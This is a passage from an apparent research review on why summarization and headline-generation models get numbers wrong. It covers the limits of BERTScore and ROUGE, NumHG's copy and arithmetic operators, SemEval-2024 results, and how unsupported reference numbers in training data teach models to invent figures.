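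BERTScore also doesn't reliably reflect the size of a numerical error. Huang, Lee and colleagues found that "Revenue increased by 4%" scored 0.9764 against the same sentence with 40%, but only 0.9639 against the one with 3.56%. One cause is that the tokenizer splits "3.56" into three tokens, so two of them have no natural match in the other sentence. Huang, Lee and colleagues also suggest that "4" matches "40" because they share a digit. This seems doubtful, since "4" and "40" are separate entries in BERT's vocabulary, so the model does not receive their individual digits. The identical surrounding text is a more likely explanation.

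BERTScore is somewhat sensitive to numbers, however. One *FinNuE* test compared a sentence with two altered versions, one with the number closest to the original and one with the number furthest from it. BERTScore ranked the closer version higher in 92% of cases when the changes were random, and in 83% when they followed rules such as adding a decimal or multiplying by ten. A harder test checked whether BERTScore gave the higher score to whichever of two different sentences had changed less. Accuracy fell to 67% for random changes and 48% for rule-based ones, compared with 50% for guessing. A version of BERT with further training on financial text did no better.

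The harder test is somewhat unfair, because it measures the size of a change by subtraction. A change from 1,000 to 1,100 counts as larger than one from 2 to 20, although most readers would consider the second more serious. But the contrast between the two tests fits the way BERTScore works. When two versions of a sentence differ only in a number, the small differences between number vectors can determine how they rank. Once the sentences differ in other ways, as generated headlines almost always do, those other differences outweigh the ones between number vectors.

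Two other studies suggest that the weakness extends beyond this dataset. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) searched for damaging changes that BERTScore fails to penalize and found that many involved altered numbers, dates or times. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested 13 widely used text embedding models, which represent a whole text as a single vector, on synthetic financial text. The models were generally poor at capturing numerical details such as the difference between 2% and 20% growth. Switching to another embedding model may therefore not solve the problem.

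### Five models on NumHG

All these tests use deliberate alterations, but with NumHG, similarity scores can be compared with the numbers that models generate themselves. Huang, Chen and colleagues trained five models on it and tested each on 5,549 articles, then repeated this for five splits of the data and averaged the results. Besides similarity scores, they report numeral accuracy, the share of headlines whose numeral matches the one in the reference. They report it separately for copy items, where the right numeral can be copied from the article, and reasoning items, where the model has to derive it.

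| Model | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore F1 | MoverScore | Numeral accuracy, all (%) | Copy items (%) | Reasoning items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 46.63 | 48.62 | 62.57 | 70.09 | 73.88 | 61.54 |
| T5 | 47.82 | 49.94 | 62.98 | 67.84 | 71.42 | 59.74 |
| Pegasus | 48.08 | 50.49 | 63.11 | 66.45 | 70.25 | 57.86 |
| Season | 48.58 | 50.98 | 63.29 | 67.81 | 71.11 | 60.35 |
| BRIO | 48.93 | 51.43 | 63.50 | 66.56 | 70.43 | 60.07 |

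ROUGE-1, BERTScore and MoverScore rank the models in the same order, with BRIO first and BART last, but BART has the highest numeral accuracy on both copy and reasoning items. The agreement among the similarity scores is not strong evidence that BRIO is better, because they all measure closeness to the same references.

The table shows that a higher ROUGE score does not guarantee more matching numerals, but it is only weak evidence of a real trade-off. The rank correlation between ROUGE-1 and overall numeral accuracy is −0.7, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. With only five models, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur about 23% of the time if the two rankings were unrelated. T5 and Season differ by only 0.03 percentage points in numeral accuracy, and if they swapped places, the correlation would be −0.5. On the reasoning items alone, it is −0.2.

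BART and BRIO are the most informative pair to compare because BRIO starts from BART. BRIO's ROUGE-1 is 2.30 points higher, but its numeral accuracy is 3.53 percentage points lower. If the headlines were ten words long, the additional mismatches would lower BRIO's ROUGE-1 by only about 0.35 points, so modest improvements in wording would more than make up for them. BRIO's ROUGE-based training objective can't fully explain BART's lead in numeral accuracy, since T5 and Pegasus also score lower than BART without that objective. The table also doesn't prove that BRIO makes more numerical errors, because numeral accuracy counts some acceptable numbers as wrong, and human judges in the same study rated BRIO's numbers the best of the five.

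### What the scores were built to measure

ROUGE measures how much of a reference's content a summary covers, and it can score thousands of summaries with little computation. It is arguably unfair to fault it for missing wrong numbers, since it was never meant to detect them. Jeong and colleagues report it as a measure of coverage and stress that neither ROUGE nor BERTScore was designed to capture factual accuracy. *Arabic Financial NLP* (2026) takes a similar position and recommends checking coverage, support in the source and numerical consistency separately.

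This is a good defence of ROUGE as one measure among several, but it does not justify choosing a summarizer by ROUGE alone where numbers matter. The defence is weaker for BERTScore, because Zhang, Kishore and colleagues describe the goal of such evaluation as measuring whether two texts are equivalent in meaning. Two similar sentences are not equivalent if one reports a 2% increase in revenue and the other a 20% increase.

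ROUGE is now less useful, even as a measure of general quality, than it was for BART and its contemporaries. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) write in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* that large language models produce such readable summaries that scores like ROUGE have saturated, meaning they no longer separate good systems from better ones.

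## The operations that lead from the article to the right number

BART's headlines matched the journalist's numeral on 74% of NumHG's copy items and 62% of its reasoning items. The reasoning items require steps as different as writing "three" as 3 and adding two death tolls. Knowing which step a number requires helps in choosing a remedy, because a model that can't add needs a different one from a model that copies the wrong figure.

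### From three operations to nine

In *Learning to Generate Correct Numeric Values in News Headlines*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2020) named three ways journalists get from a number in an article to one in a headline: copying a figure such as 2.6% unchanged, rounding 1.67% to 1.7%, or paraphrasing 5,981 as 6K, which also involves rounding. Chu and colleagues collected 65,226 Chinese financial articles. Nearly 30% of the headline numbers did not occur in the article, so a system that could only copy would get all of those wrong.

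Chu and colleagues found that the better way to feed numbers to a model depended on whether the headline copied its numbers or needed a new one. They trained one Transformer with every number as a single token and another with numbers split into digits. The first did better when all the headline's numbers came straight from the article, with an F1 score of 50.8 for correct numbers against 41.4. The second did better when the headline had a new number, probably because it could round a figure digit by digit, but it still scored only 21.5, against 18.1 for the first. For the article on the 1.67% fall in the NASDAQ index, their basic model wrote that the index "drops over 1%", which is faithful but much less precise than the journalist's 1.7%.

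*NQuAD* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2021) tests the choice of number with 71,998 reading questions. Each question blanks out a number in a headline and offers four numerals from the article, chosen to be as close as possible to the missing one. In one question, the mortgage rates of five banks are approaching nearly ___%, and the options are 0.04, 1.986, 2 and 2.5. The answer is 2. Guessing would get 25% of the questions right. Picking the option whose sentence most resembled the headline got 48%, and the best model in the study got 70%. Chen, Huang and colleagues report in their overview of the SemEval competition that a small T5 model had reached 90% by 2024.

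Chen, Huang and Chen centred their test on selection because, by their estimate, journalists copy, paraphrase or round about 93% of the numbers in news headlines. All four answer options come from the article, so the test leaves out most of the other 7%, including headlines like "Mexico Gunmen Kill 35". Any scheme of this kind also faces ambiguous cases. The article in the mortgage item mentions both 1.986% and "approaching 2%", so the journalist could have rounded the first figure or copied the second.

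NumHG includes numbers that a model has to calculate. After looking at 3,000 items, Huang, Chen and colleagues defined nine operators, which work like small functions. For example, Add(19,16) gives 35.

| Operator | What it does | Example | Share of NumHG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Takes a numeral from the article unchanged | "4-minute mash-up" → 4 | 65.00% |
| Trans | Turns a number word into digits | "three children" → 3 | 17.37% |
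| Paraphrase | Rewrites a number on another scale | 7,000 → 7, followed by "K" | 8.27% |
| Round | Keeps a given number of decimal places | 34.65 → 34.7 | 3.10% |
| Subtract | Takes one number from another | a tax rise from 6% to 9.5% → 3.5 points | 2.15% |
| Add | Adds two numbers | 19 dead and 16 dead → 35 | 1.73% |
| Span | Selects a stretch of text | "the twins" → 2 | 1.34% |
| Divide | Divides one number by another | 60 deaths in 2 years → 30 a year | 0.54% |
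| Multiply | Multiplies two numbers | "two dozen" → 24 | 0.50% |

The examples for Copy, Trans and Paraphrase are real items from the dataset, which *Noot Noot at SemEval-2024 Task 7* (Bahad, Bhaskar and Krishnamurthy, 2024) prints in full. Those for Span, Divide and Multiply are invented. Span is the vaguest of the nine operations because its definition doesn't make clear how it differs from Copy. The example assumes that Span covers phrases that convey a number without a numeral or number word.

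Copy, Trans and Paraphrase keep the quantity and change at most its notation. Round changes the quantity slightly, and the four arithmetic operators can produce a quantity that the article never states. Copy, Trans, Paraphrase and Round together make up 93.7% of NumHG, close to the 93% estimate for Chinese financial news. Arithmetic makes up only 4.9%, so the Mexican headline is unusual.

The published accuracies imply that about two thirds of the test items are copy items, which matches the shares only if Trans and Paraphrase items count as reasoning items. In that case, nearly three quarters of the reasoning items only require a change of notation, such as writing "three" as 3 or 7,000 as 7K, and only about one in seven needs arithmetic. BART's 62% accuracy on reasoning items therefore mostly reflects how well it changes notation.

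### The right operands

The addition is the easiest part of deriving 35. To fill the blank in "Mexico Gunmen Kill ___", a reader first has to work out that it counts only the people killed in the attacks the article reports as news, which are the 19 men in Chihuahua city and the 16 people in Ciudad Madero. Add(19,16) is justified only if these two groups do not overlap, which the reader can infer because the attacks were in different cities. By contrast, the toll of more than 60 at rehab clinics over nearly two years may already include the 19, so adding those two figures could count the same deaths twice.

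In this case the reader can work out the operands (the numbers that go into the operation) from the result. The six figures in the article's opening form 15 pairs, and only 19 and 16 add up to 35. Often, though, several operations produce the same number. Huang, Chen and colleagues give the headline "Toddler Left in Car Puts It in Drive, Hits 2 Cars". The article mentions a "2-year-old daughter" and says that the car struck "two other vehicles". Copy(2) and Trans(two) both produce 2, but Copy(2) takes the child's age. The correct derivation is Trans(two), because the 2 in the headline is the number of cars hit.

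A model that used the toddler's age would write the same headline as one that counted the cars, so nobody could tell from the headline which the model had done. The mistake would show only in an article where the two numbers differed, for example one where the toddler was three and hit two cars.

A model can copy a number from the right place in an article and still attach it to the wrong thing. In the story about the man who vanished from an Australian town, 11 is the town's population, and all 11 residents are under investigation. BART's headline has "All 11 People in This Town" as top suspects, and Pegasus makes a similar claim. In the first version of their paper, Huang, Chen and colleagues count both as errors because the article names only three top suspects: a pie-maker, a gardener and a bartender. Both models performed Copy(11) correctly. BRIO also used 11, but for the people under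 investigation, which is correct.

### How annotators recorded the operations

Huang, Chen and colleagues hired annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to label their 27,746 articles from Newser. For each article, the annotators saw the headline with one number blanked out and first judged whether they could recover the number from the article. If they could not, they had to explain why, and the item became an "unanswerable question". Otherwise, they wrote an equation using the nine operators.

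A program then calculated the result and accepted the equation only if the result equalled the journalist's number and every number or phrase in the equation occurred in the article. This check catches arithmetic errors, but it would accept either Copy(2) or Trans(two) for the toddler headline. Huang, Chen and colleagues therefore added a human check. Three annotators from a pool of 840 worked on each item, and an answer stood if at least two agreed. If not, the item went to three new annotators.

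Agreement (kappa) was 0.78 overall, 0.89 for numbers that annotators could copy directly and 0.71 for those that required reasoning. Because the program rejected any equation that did not produce the journalist's number, annotators who disagreed about an equation usually disagreed about how to reach that number. The check also let annotators try combinations of figures until one fit, whether or not the journalist had calculated the number that way. The operator labels are good enough for comparing large groups of items, but individual labels call for some caution, especially for numbers that required reasoning.

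The data also differ slightly from their description. Huang, Chen and colleagues state that they kept only headlines with a single number, yet Bahad and colleagues print items such as "Dow Up 240, Retakes 7K Mark", which has two. Fan, Yang and He (2024) report in *CTYUN-AI at SemEval-2024 Task 7* that 37 of the competition's 23,729 training and validation items have a tenth label, SRound. In the same data, Copy accounts for 67% of the labels and the four arithmetic operators for 4.4%, so copying is still far more common than arithmetic.

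### Which operations go wrong

Qian, Zhang and colleagues used the labels to break down models' errors by operation in *Teaching Large Language Models Number-Focused Headline Generation With Key Element Rationales*. They removed duplicates and headlines with more than one number, leaving 18,315 articles for training and 3,579 for testing. They compared BART with three systems built on Mistral-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters. One of these, their own system TEN, writes out its reasoning before the headline. All the systems wrote whole headlines, and an error means that the headline's numeral did not match the reference.

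The table gives BART's and TEN's error rates for each operator. The last column gives each operator's share of BART's errors, calculated by multiplying BART's error rate for that operator by the number of times the operator is used.

| Operator | Uses in test set | BART's error rate | TEN's error rate | Share of BART's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 2,494 | 23.5% | 18.9% | 46.4% |
| Trans | 682 | 34.0% | 27.6% | 18.4% |
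| Paraphrase | 376 | 26.6% | 20.2% | 7.9% |
| Round | 133 | 60.9% | 48.1% | 6.4% |
| Subtract | 89 | 96.6% | 75.3% | 6.8% |
| Add | 76 | 78.9% | 60.5% | 4.8% |
| Span | 85 | 68.2% | 58.8% | 4.6% |
| Divide | 28 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 2.1% |
| Multiply | 33 | 93.9% | 81.8% | 2.5% |

BART almost never got a difference, product or quotient right, and it got nearly four in five sums wrong. But arithmetic is so rare in headlines that the four arithmetic operations account for only about 16% of its errors. Copy, the easiest operation, accounts for about 46% because journalists use it so often. If BART had done all the arithmetic perfectly, its error rate across all these operations would have fallen from 31.5% to 26.4%. Halving its Copy errors instead would have lowered the rate to 24.2%.

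The operator uses add up to 3,996, more than the 3,579 test articles, probably because some equations contain two or more operators and are counted more than once. This would also explain why BART's error rate is higher here than the 28.4% per article that Qian and colleagues report. The effect is too small to change the ranking of the causes.

TEN made about a fifth fewer errors than BART, but the share from each operation barely changed. Copy still accounted for 46% of the errors and arithmetic for 16%. Writing out the reasoning did not make addition and subtraction easy for a model of this size. NP-Problem, a Mistral-based system from the SemEval competition that does not write out its reasoning, did better than TEN on Round, Subtract and Add, but by only ten, six and three items respectively.

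Copying a number fails almost a quarter of the time, but some of these failures don't involve a wrong number. Huang, Chen and colleagues sorted BRIO's mismatched headlines by hand according to what had happened in each.

| What BRIO's headline contained | Copy items | Reasoning items |
|---|---|---|
| No numeral | 23.6% | 11.8% |
| More than one numeral | 13.9% | 9.3% |
| A different number copied from the article | 37.6% | 46.2% |
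| A derived number that did not match | 24.9% | 32.6% |

On copy items, 37% of the mismatched headlines had either no numeral or more than one, and neither is a numerical error in itself. The largest group had copied another number, which may have been accurate in a headline with a different angle. On reasoning items, the most common failure was copying a figure where the journalist had derived one ("Mexico Gunmen Kill 19" would be an example). Wrong inputs and wrong calculations together made up about a third of these failures, so many of them happened before the model attempted any derivation.

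### Filling in a missing number

Giving the model the rest of the headline is one way to separate picking a topic from finding its number. SemEval-2024 did this in a fill-in-the-blank task with 4,921 test items. The system received the article and a headline such as "Mexico Gunmen Kill ___" and had to supply the number.

The best entry, by Fan and colleagues, answered 95% correctly. They further trained Qwen-72B-Chat, a language model with 72 billion parameters, on NumHG and mathematical word problems. Three other teams reached 94%, using a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, a T5 model with a calculator, and Mistral-7B. The lowest score was 60%.

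These systems made far fewer errors than BART did when it wrote headlines freely. Better models explain only part of the difference. The Mistral-based system of Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NCL_NLP at SemEval-2024 Task 7*, was one of the systems that filled in 94% of the blanks correctly, but the team's entry for whole headlines matched the reference numeral only 62% of the time. Finding the number is usually easy once the words of the headline fix what it counts. Many mismatches in free headlines must therefore come from the choice of what to report.

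Chen, Huang and colleagues also analysed the top four systems' errors. The percentages they report are consistent with a set of 111 items. A system that scores 95% would miss about 246 items, so the 111 are probably those that all four systems missed, roughly 2% of the test. The next table compares these percentages with GPT-3.5's accuracy on each operator without training on the task, which Alinejad, Moosavi Monazzah and Eetemadi (2024) measured in *IUST-NLPLAB at SemEval-2024 Task 7*.

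| Operator | Share of NumHG | Share of items the top systems missed | Ratio | Accuracy of untrained GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 65.0% | 23.4% | 0.4 | 82% |
| Trans | 17.4% | 9.9% | 0.6 | 81% |
| Paraphrase | 8.3% | 11.7% | 1.4 | 54% |
| Round | 3.1% | 21.6% | 7.0 | 2% |
| Subtract | 2.2% | 7.2% | 3.4 | 50% |
| Add | 1.7% | 11.7% | 6.8 | 46% |
| Span | 1.3% | 4.5% | 3.4 | 50% |
| Divide | 0.5% | 4.5% | 8.3 | 54% |
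| Multiply | 0.5% | 5.4% | 10.8 | 40% |

Round accounts for 3% of the dataset but almost 22% of the missed items, the largest percentage-point gap of any operator. Multiply and Divide have higher ratios, but if the set has 111 items, those ratios are based on six and five items, respectively. GPT-3.5 got about half the arithmetic items right but almost none of the rounding items.

A model cannot work out from the article whether the journalist rounded a number, or to how many places, even though rounding is no harder than multiplication. In one item, the article reports that 31.1 million people watched Michael Jackson's memorial. The journalist kept the decimal, but Fan and colleagues' system answered 31. For the record car auction, the journalist rounded 34.65 to 34.7, but at least one system answered 34.65. Zhao, Wang and colleagues print an item in which an official warns that bank bailouts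 could cost $23.7 trillion. Their model filled the blank with 24 and explained that the headline needed a whole number, though nothing in the headline indicates this. The same explanation describes 23.7 as having two digits after the decimal point, so it is a poor guide to how the model arrived at its answer.

Fan and colleagues tried to repair such errors by replacing the system's answer with a number from the article whenever the two were within 0.5 of each other. This rule turns 31 into 31.1, and they report that it improved their test score. It would also undo correct rounding, for example by turning 34.7 for the auction into 34.65. The rule can still improve the score overall because NumHG has about 21 Copy items for every Round item.

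Most of the rounding answers quoted here are faithful to their articles. Saying that 31 million people watched the memorial, for example, does not mislead the reader. The high share of Round among the missed items therefore reflects journalists' habits more than models' factual errors. The missed Add and Subtract items are more worrying, because a wrong sum or difference usually gives the reader a figure the article does not support. Items in which a system takes a number from the wrong person are also more worrying, as in the headline about the mother of three, where none of the top four systems counted the right children.

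Choosing the operation can itself be hard. Alinejad and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to name the operator that an item required. It was right 81% of the time, compared with about 67% for always answering "Copy". It correctly labeled 90% of the Copy items but only 5% of the Subtract items and none of the Add, Multiply or Divide items. The data contained so few examples of arithmetic that the model had learned to favor Copy.

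### Newer models on similar tasks

These scores date from 2020 to 2025, and most of the models were small or are now old. Arithmetic is now much less of an obstacle. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from August, describes the older mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH as saturated. GSM8K consists of word problems, many of which need several steps of arithmetic, so a current large model should be able to add 19 and 16 easily.

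The survey nevertheless finds that models make elementary mistakes with numbers, such as judging 9.11 to be larger than 9.9, and that small changes in the wording of a problem can alter their answers. Sensitivity to wording matters for headlines because articles rarely set out their figures as clearly as a math exercise does. In an example from Qian and colleagues, the number in the headline "10 Cops Injured in St. Louis" comes from adding "at least nine" city officers and "a Highway Patrol trooper", which requires reading "a" as one.

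Recent tests of notation are relevant to Trans and Paraphrase, the two most common operators after Copy. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), models saw one worked example and then had to pick the larger of two numbers in different notations. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right more than 92% of the time and erred most often when the two numbers were close. Among open models with seven or eight billion parameters, the best was right 70% of the time and the worst did no better than chance.

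Mistral-7B was among the weakest models. It nearly always chose the second number, whatever the values, because it was imitating the worked example. Yet a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B filled in 94% of the blanks at SemEval. The two results do not conflict, because the versions and the training differ, but they suggest that a model can learn to complete headlines well without being able to judge reliably how large the numbers are.

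Even models that calculate well make more errors when numbers are in unfamiliar notation. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, gave language models the same arithmetic problems in different scripts and number formats. The models came close to human performance on standard arithmetic, but their accuracy fell substantially when the numerals were in a script or format rare in training data. A few worked examples, or an explicit list matching the unfamiliar numerals to familiar ones, restored much of the lost accuracy. This suggests that the models could do the calculation but often misread the numbers, a risk when summarizing articles in languages that use their own digits.

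## Training references whose numbers the article does not support

All nine operators work on content in the article, but some headline numbers have no basis there. One NumHG article reports that a car crashed into a day care centre near Orlando, "killing one child and injuring about a dozen more". The journalist's headline gives the number of injured as 10, which appears nowhere in the article. Huang, Chen and colleagues classed the item as unanswerable after three annotators had checked it. An arithmetic check alone could have missed the problem, because adding the 9 from the date (9 April) to the one child killed gives 10.

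The journalist may have had a more exact count from elsewhere. A model has only "about a dozen", yet training rewards it for writing 10. This suggests a cause of numerical errors that lies in the training data:

1. Many references contain numbers that their sources do not support.
2. The training objective rewards the model for reproducing those numbers.
3. The model therefore learns to write a plausible number where the source gives none.

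### How common unsupported references are

XSum is especially prone to this problem because each reference is the article's opening sentence, which is removed from the source text. Journalists often use that sentence to report what happened, when, and to how many people, so any figure they give only there is missing from the source.

Zhao and colleagues found that fewer than 16% of the references in XSum's test set have quantity tokens that also appear in the article. Across all of XSum, 55% of references contain a quantity. If the test set has the same share, at most 29% of its references that contain a quantity (16 in every 55) have quantity tokens that also appear in the article.

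Some of the other 71% may still be supported, because a search for identical tokens misses "three" in the article when the reference has "3", and it misses any figure the journalist derived, such as 35 from adding 19 and 16. One reference that Zhao and colleagues print mentions a "three-car" crash. The article supports the number by referring to "all three vehicles", but a search for the token "three-car" would not find it. A search can also wrongly count a number as supported when the article uses the same numeral for something else.

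Two studies of CNN/DailyMail suggest that automatic searches for unsupported details can greatly exaggerate the problem. Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, used software to look for the dates, numbers and names from 100 references in the corresponding articles. For 74 of the references, at least one was missing from the article. But when Tejaswin, Naik and Liu (2021), in *How well do you know your summarization datasets?*, read 200 references themselves, they found that only 18% contained a key name or fact that the article lacked. For XSum the two results are much closer, at 83% and 55%, so more than half of the references contain unsupported content even by the human count.

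Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, applied a stricter standard to XSum. Three trained annotators marked every unsupported stretch of text in 500 references, and in 76.9% of the references all three marked at least one word. Of the 500 references, 73.1% added information from outside the article and 7.4% misrepresented something in it. One reference dates a London mayoral election to 2016. The article never mentions that year, but it says that the current mayor will step down "next year", so a reader who knew the publication date could work out the year.

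None of these human counts separates numbers from names and other facts, so the share of XSum references with an unsupported number is uncertain. The 71% from token matching is best treated as a rough upper estimate.

Unsupported numbers in headline datasets often arise because the model sees only part of the article. For *Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation*, Matsumaru, Takase and Okazaki (2020) had three people judge whether headlines followed from their sources. They tested 1,000 headlines from Gigaword, the news collection that Rush and colleagues used, and 1,000 Japanese headlines from the JAMUL dataset. The judges accepted reasonable rounding, such as "70,000 employees" for "69,700 local people to work".

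| Dataset | Source given to the model | Headlines that follow from that source | Headlines that follow from the full article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword | first sentence | 70.3% | 92.8% |
| JAMUL | first three sentences | 61.4% | 94.2% |

About three quarters of the unsupported Gigaword headlines, and 85% of the Japanese ones, were unsupported only because the dataset left out part of the article. Developers who shorten long articles to fit a model's input limit risk creating unsupported references in the same way.

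The problem also occurs in languages other than English and Japanese. *mFACE* (2022) reports the results of running an entailment checker on XLSum, a news dataset in 45 languages. The checker classified 69% of the Japanese training summaries as supported by their source, but only 28% of the Punjabi ones, and less than half in all but three languages. Some of the low figures may be due to the checker working poorly in those languages.

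### Why training rewards unsupported numbers

The training objective does not measure whether the article supports the reference. If the reference has 10 where the article has "about a dozen", training still makes the model more likely to write 10.

Log loss heavily penalizes a model for giving such references low probability. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, point out that this loss, the negative log probability of the reference, grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. They classified 300 Gigaword headlines by hand and found that 35% required new facts. In one, Microsoft makes a software upgrade available on "Thursday", which the source sentence does not mention. The average loss was 34.3 for headlines that required new facts and 20.5 for the rest. The 35% that required new facts therefore accounted for about 47% of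 the total loss, so training can reduce the loss substantially by making them more probable.

A dataset of medical reviews shows what the model can learn from this. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, publishes plain-language summaries alongside its technical abstracts. Flores and Cohan found that some of the plain-language summaries include the phrase "The evidence is current to", followed by a date that is not in the abstract. Suppose that a share a of the references contains this phrase, and that nothing in an abstract indicates whether its reference will. If the model starts the phrase with probability q, its average log probability for this choice is

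a log q + (1 − a) log(1 − q)

Setting the derivative a/q − (1 − a)/(1 − q) to zero gives q = a. The model therefore does best when it starts the phrase as often as the references do, whether or not it has a date to complete the phrase.

Decoding can then make the phrase more frequent than it was in the training data. If the model gives "The evidence is current to" a probability of 0.6 and the alternative 0.4, greedy decoding starts the phrase every time. The only natural continuation is a date, and if the source doesn't contain one, the model can only pick a date that was common in similar references. If the phrase's probability is 0.4 instead, greedy decoding never starts it, and the unsupported references do no visible harm. These figures are invented, and a real model has other clues in the text, but the example shows how an error can begin several words before the number.

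### Dates and percentages from nowhere

Summarizers trained on the Cochrane data do invent such dates. Flores and Cohan reproduce several systems' summaries of one review of a treatment in pregnancy. BART's summary ends with a statement that the evidence is up to date as of February 2019. An earlier system gives September 2016, and another gives both May 2017 and March 2017, so at most one of the four dates can be right.

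Matsumaru and colleagues found a similar case in headlines. The source sentence says that home sales made their largest monthly gain in years but gives no percentage. The headline generated by UniLM, a pre-trained Transformer, reads "home sales rise #.# percent in november", where # stands for a digit in that dataset, although the article dates from August. The model apparently learned that headlines about home sales contain a percentage and a month, and supplied both.

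Flores and Cohan trained one version of BART further on each of five datasets and counted how often its output contained a date, number, name or medical term missing from the source. Two of the datasets, ASSET and MedEasi, contain sentences rewritten in simpler language.

| Dataset | References with an unsupported item | BART outputs with an unsupported item |
|---|---|---|
| ASSET | 14% | 17.0% |
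| Cochrane | 68% | 69.3% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 74% | 68.1% |
| MedEasi | 80% | 35.7% |
| XSum | 83% | 76.9% |

On four of the datasets, BART's rate of unsupported items is within seven percentage points of the references' rate. MedEasi is a clear exception, with BART's rate less than half that of the references. Since the starting model was the same each time, the differences in BART's rate between datasets must come from the datasets. Unsupported items in the references are an obvious possible cause, but the datasets also differ in subject, length and task. The token search also produces false alarms in both columns, particularly on CNN/DailyMail.

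Matsumaru and colleagues found more direct evidence of a causal link. When they removed training pairs whose headlines the articles did not support, their model generated more truthful headlines.

A model can learn the journalists' habit of adding facts without having their knowledge. Maynez and colleagues assumed that the journalists' additions were true, but found that more than 90% of the unsupported content from their best summarizer was false. BART did better in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021), which checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 of BART's XSum summaries. About 30% of the items were not in the source, and roughly half of those were true.

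Many of the true additions may be facts that a model can learn from pre-training. In one of BART's summaries, "Mr Juncker" became "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". Pre-training can also supply the year of a scheduled election, and a GPT model in the study by Maynez and colleagues correctly added 2016 to its summary of the London article. Pre-training data cannot include the number of people hurt in yesterday's crash, so added casualty figures are probably wrong more often than added job titles. Cao and colleagues do not report numbers separately, so their results cannot confirm this.

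### Financial fine-tuning of a newer model

Decoder-only models have a training objective of the same form, so they could learn the same behavior. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, tested an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, a decoder-only model. They trained one copy further on 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing, including summaries, and another on the same examples plus 500 questions about finance and 2,000 calculation exercises.

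Each version then summarized 240 short financial texts, 160 synthetic and 80 from American companies' annual reports. Half of the texts contained no absolute amounts, though some had percentages. A program counted the summaries containing a sum of money, such as "USD 1.3 billion", that it could not trace to the source.

| Model | Additional training examples | All 240 texts | 120 texts without amounts |
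|---|---|---|---|
| Original Mistral-7B | none | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| Financial writing | 1,000 | 82.5% | 96.7% |
| Financial writing, questions and calculations | 3,500 | 90.8% | 90.0% |

The original model almost never invented an amount when the text had none, whereas both fine-tuned versions nearly always did. In one text, a company's data centre revenue rose by 142%, and the original model's summary repeats this figure. The summary from the version trained on financial writing instead gives revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of USD 1,038 million, none of which is in the text.

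The same amounts recur in summaries of unrelated texts. "USD 1011 million" appears in 50% of the summaries by the version with calculation exercises and in none by the other two. "USD 3.3 billion" appears in 37% of the summaries by the version trained only on financial writing. Li and Liu used greedy decoding, which may explain some of this repetition. When a model has written "operating cash flow of USD" and has no amount to copy, the most probable continuation can be the same for many texts.

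The overall rate was higher with calculation practice than without it. Because the version with calculations also had 3.5 times as many training examples, Li and Liu trained a control on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone. Invented amounts appeared in 64.6% of the control's summaries, 26.2 percentage points less than with the calculation version. Li and Liu conclude that the kind of training data matters more than the volume.

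The control is weaker than it sounds, because on synthetic texts it tended to repeat one sentence until it reached the length limit, which left little room for inventions. Li and Liu accept that this makes the 64.6% too low, but maintain that it does not affect the gap of 26.2 points. It must affect the gap, because the gap is calculated from the 64.6%. On the texts without amounts, the version trained with calculations did slightly better than the one trained only on financial writing, at 90.0% against 96.7%. It is therefore doubtful that calculation exercises make inventions more common.

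The study has other weaknesses:

- The training sets are small and synthetic, so a model could easily pick up a few stock phrases from them. Larger and more varied data might have a milder effect.
- The detector also flags amounts that a model has copied faithfully. In a human check of a sample, seven of the 94 summaries it flagged for invented amounts were false alarms, and six of those seven came from the original model.
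- The abstract gives 98% for the version with calculations, while the tables give 90.8%. The original model's rate appears as both 5.4% and 5.8%, and the listed count of 15 summaries out of 240 would make it 6.3%.

None of these explains away the main result. When a text contained no amounts, the rate at which summaries included a sum of money rose from 0.8% to 96.7%, and such a sum cannot have been copied from the text.

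A more serious limitation is that Li and Liu do not show whether the amounts in their training summaries appeared in the matching inputs. If the amounts were missing from the inputs, the experiment is a strong example of a model learning from unsupported references. Otherwise, the model learned to invent amounts from faithful references. This is possible if nearly every training summary contained an amount, because the model would have seen few summaries that rightly left one out. Li and Liu note that the calculation exercises did not teach the model when to avoid giving a number. Training on NumHG could teach a similar habit, since every headline in it was selected for containing a numeral.

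The original model's 0.8% also suggests that unsupported references are less of a problem for general assistants than they were for summarizers trained on XSum. The problem can return when a company fine-tunes an assistant on its own documents.

### What unsupported references leave unexplained

Some errors occur even though the article contains the right number. On NumHG's copy items, the five models matched the journalist's numeral only 70% to 74% of the time, and at least some of the mismatches were errors. Unsupported references might contribute indirectly by making a model rely less on the source in general, but they do not explain why it would use one number from the article instead of another.

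The human annotations of XSum also suggest that the references are not the only cause of errors. Maynez and colleagues found that between 63% and 72% of the summaries from four models added outside information, compared with 73.1% of the references, so the models could have learned to add information from the references. But between 17% and 20% of the models' summaries misrepresented something in the article, compared with 7.4% of the references.

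Models trained on the same references also differ in how often they produce unsupported content. Two of the four models were Transformers with the same basic design, but one started from BERT's pre-trained weights and the other from random weights. The pre-trained model had unsupported content in 73.1% of its summaries, and the other in 79.3%. Maynez and colleagues conclude that the unsupported content is partly due to the models' own shortcomings, including a limited ability to draw inferences from a whole document. When a model gives a wrong number on a copy item, the cause could be how the encoder represents the article or how the decoder selects from it.

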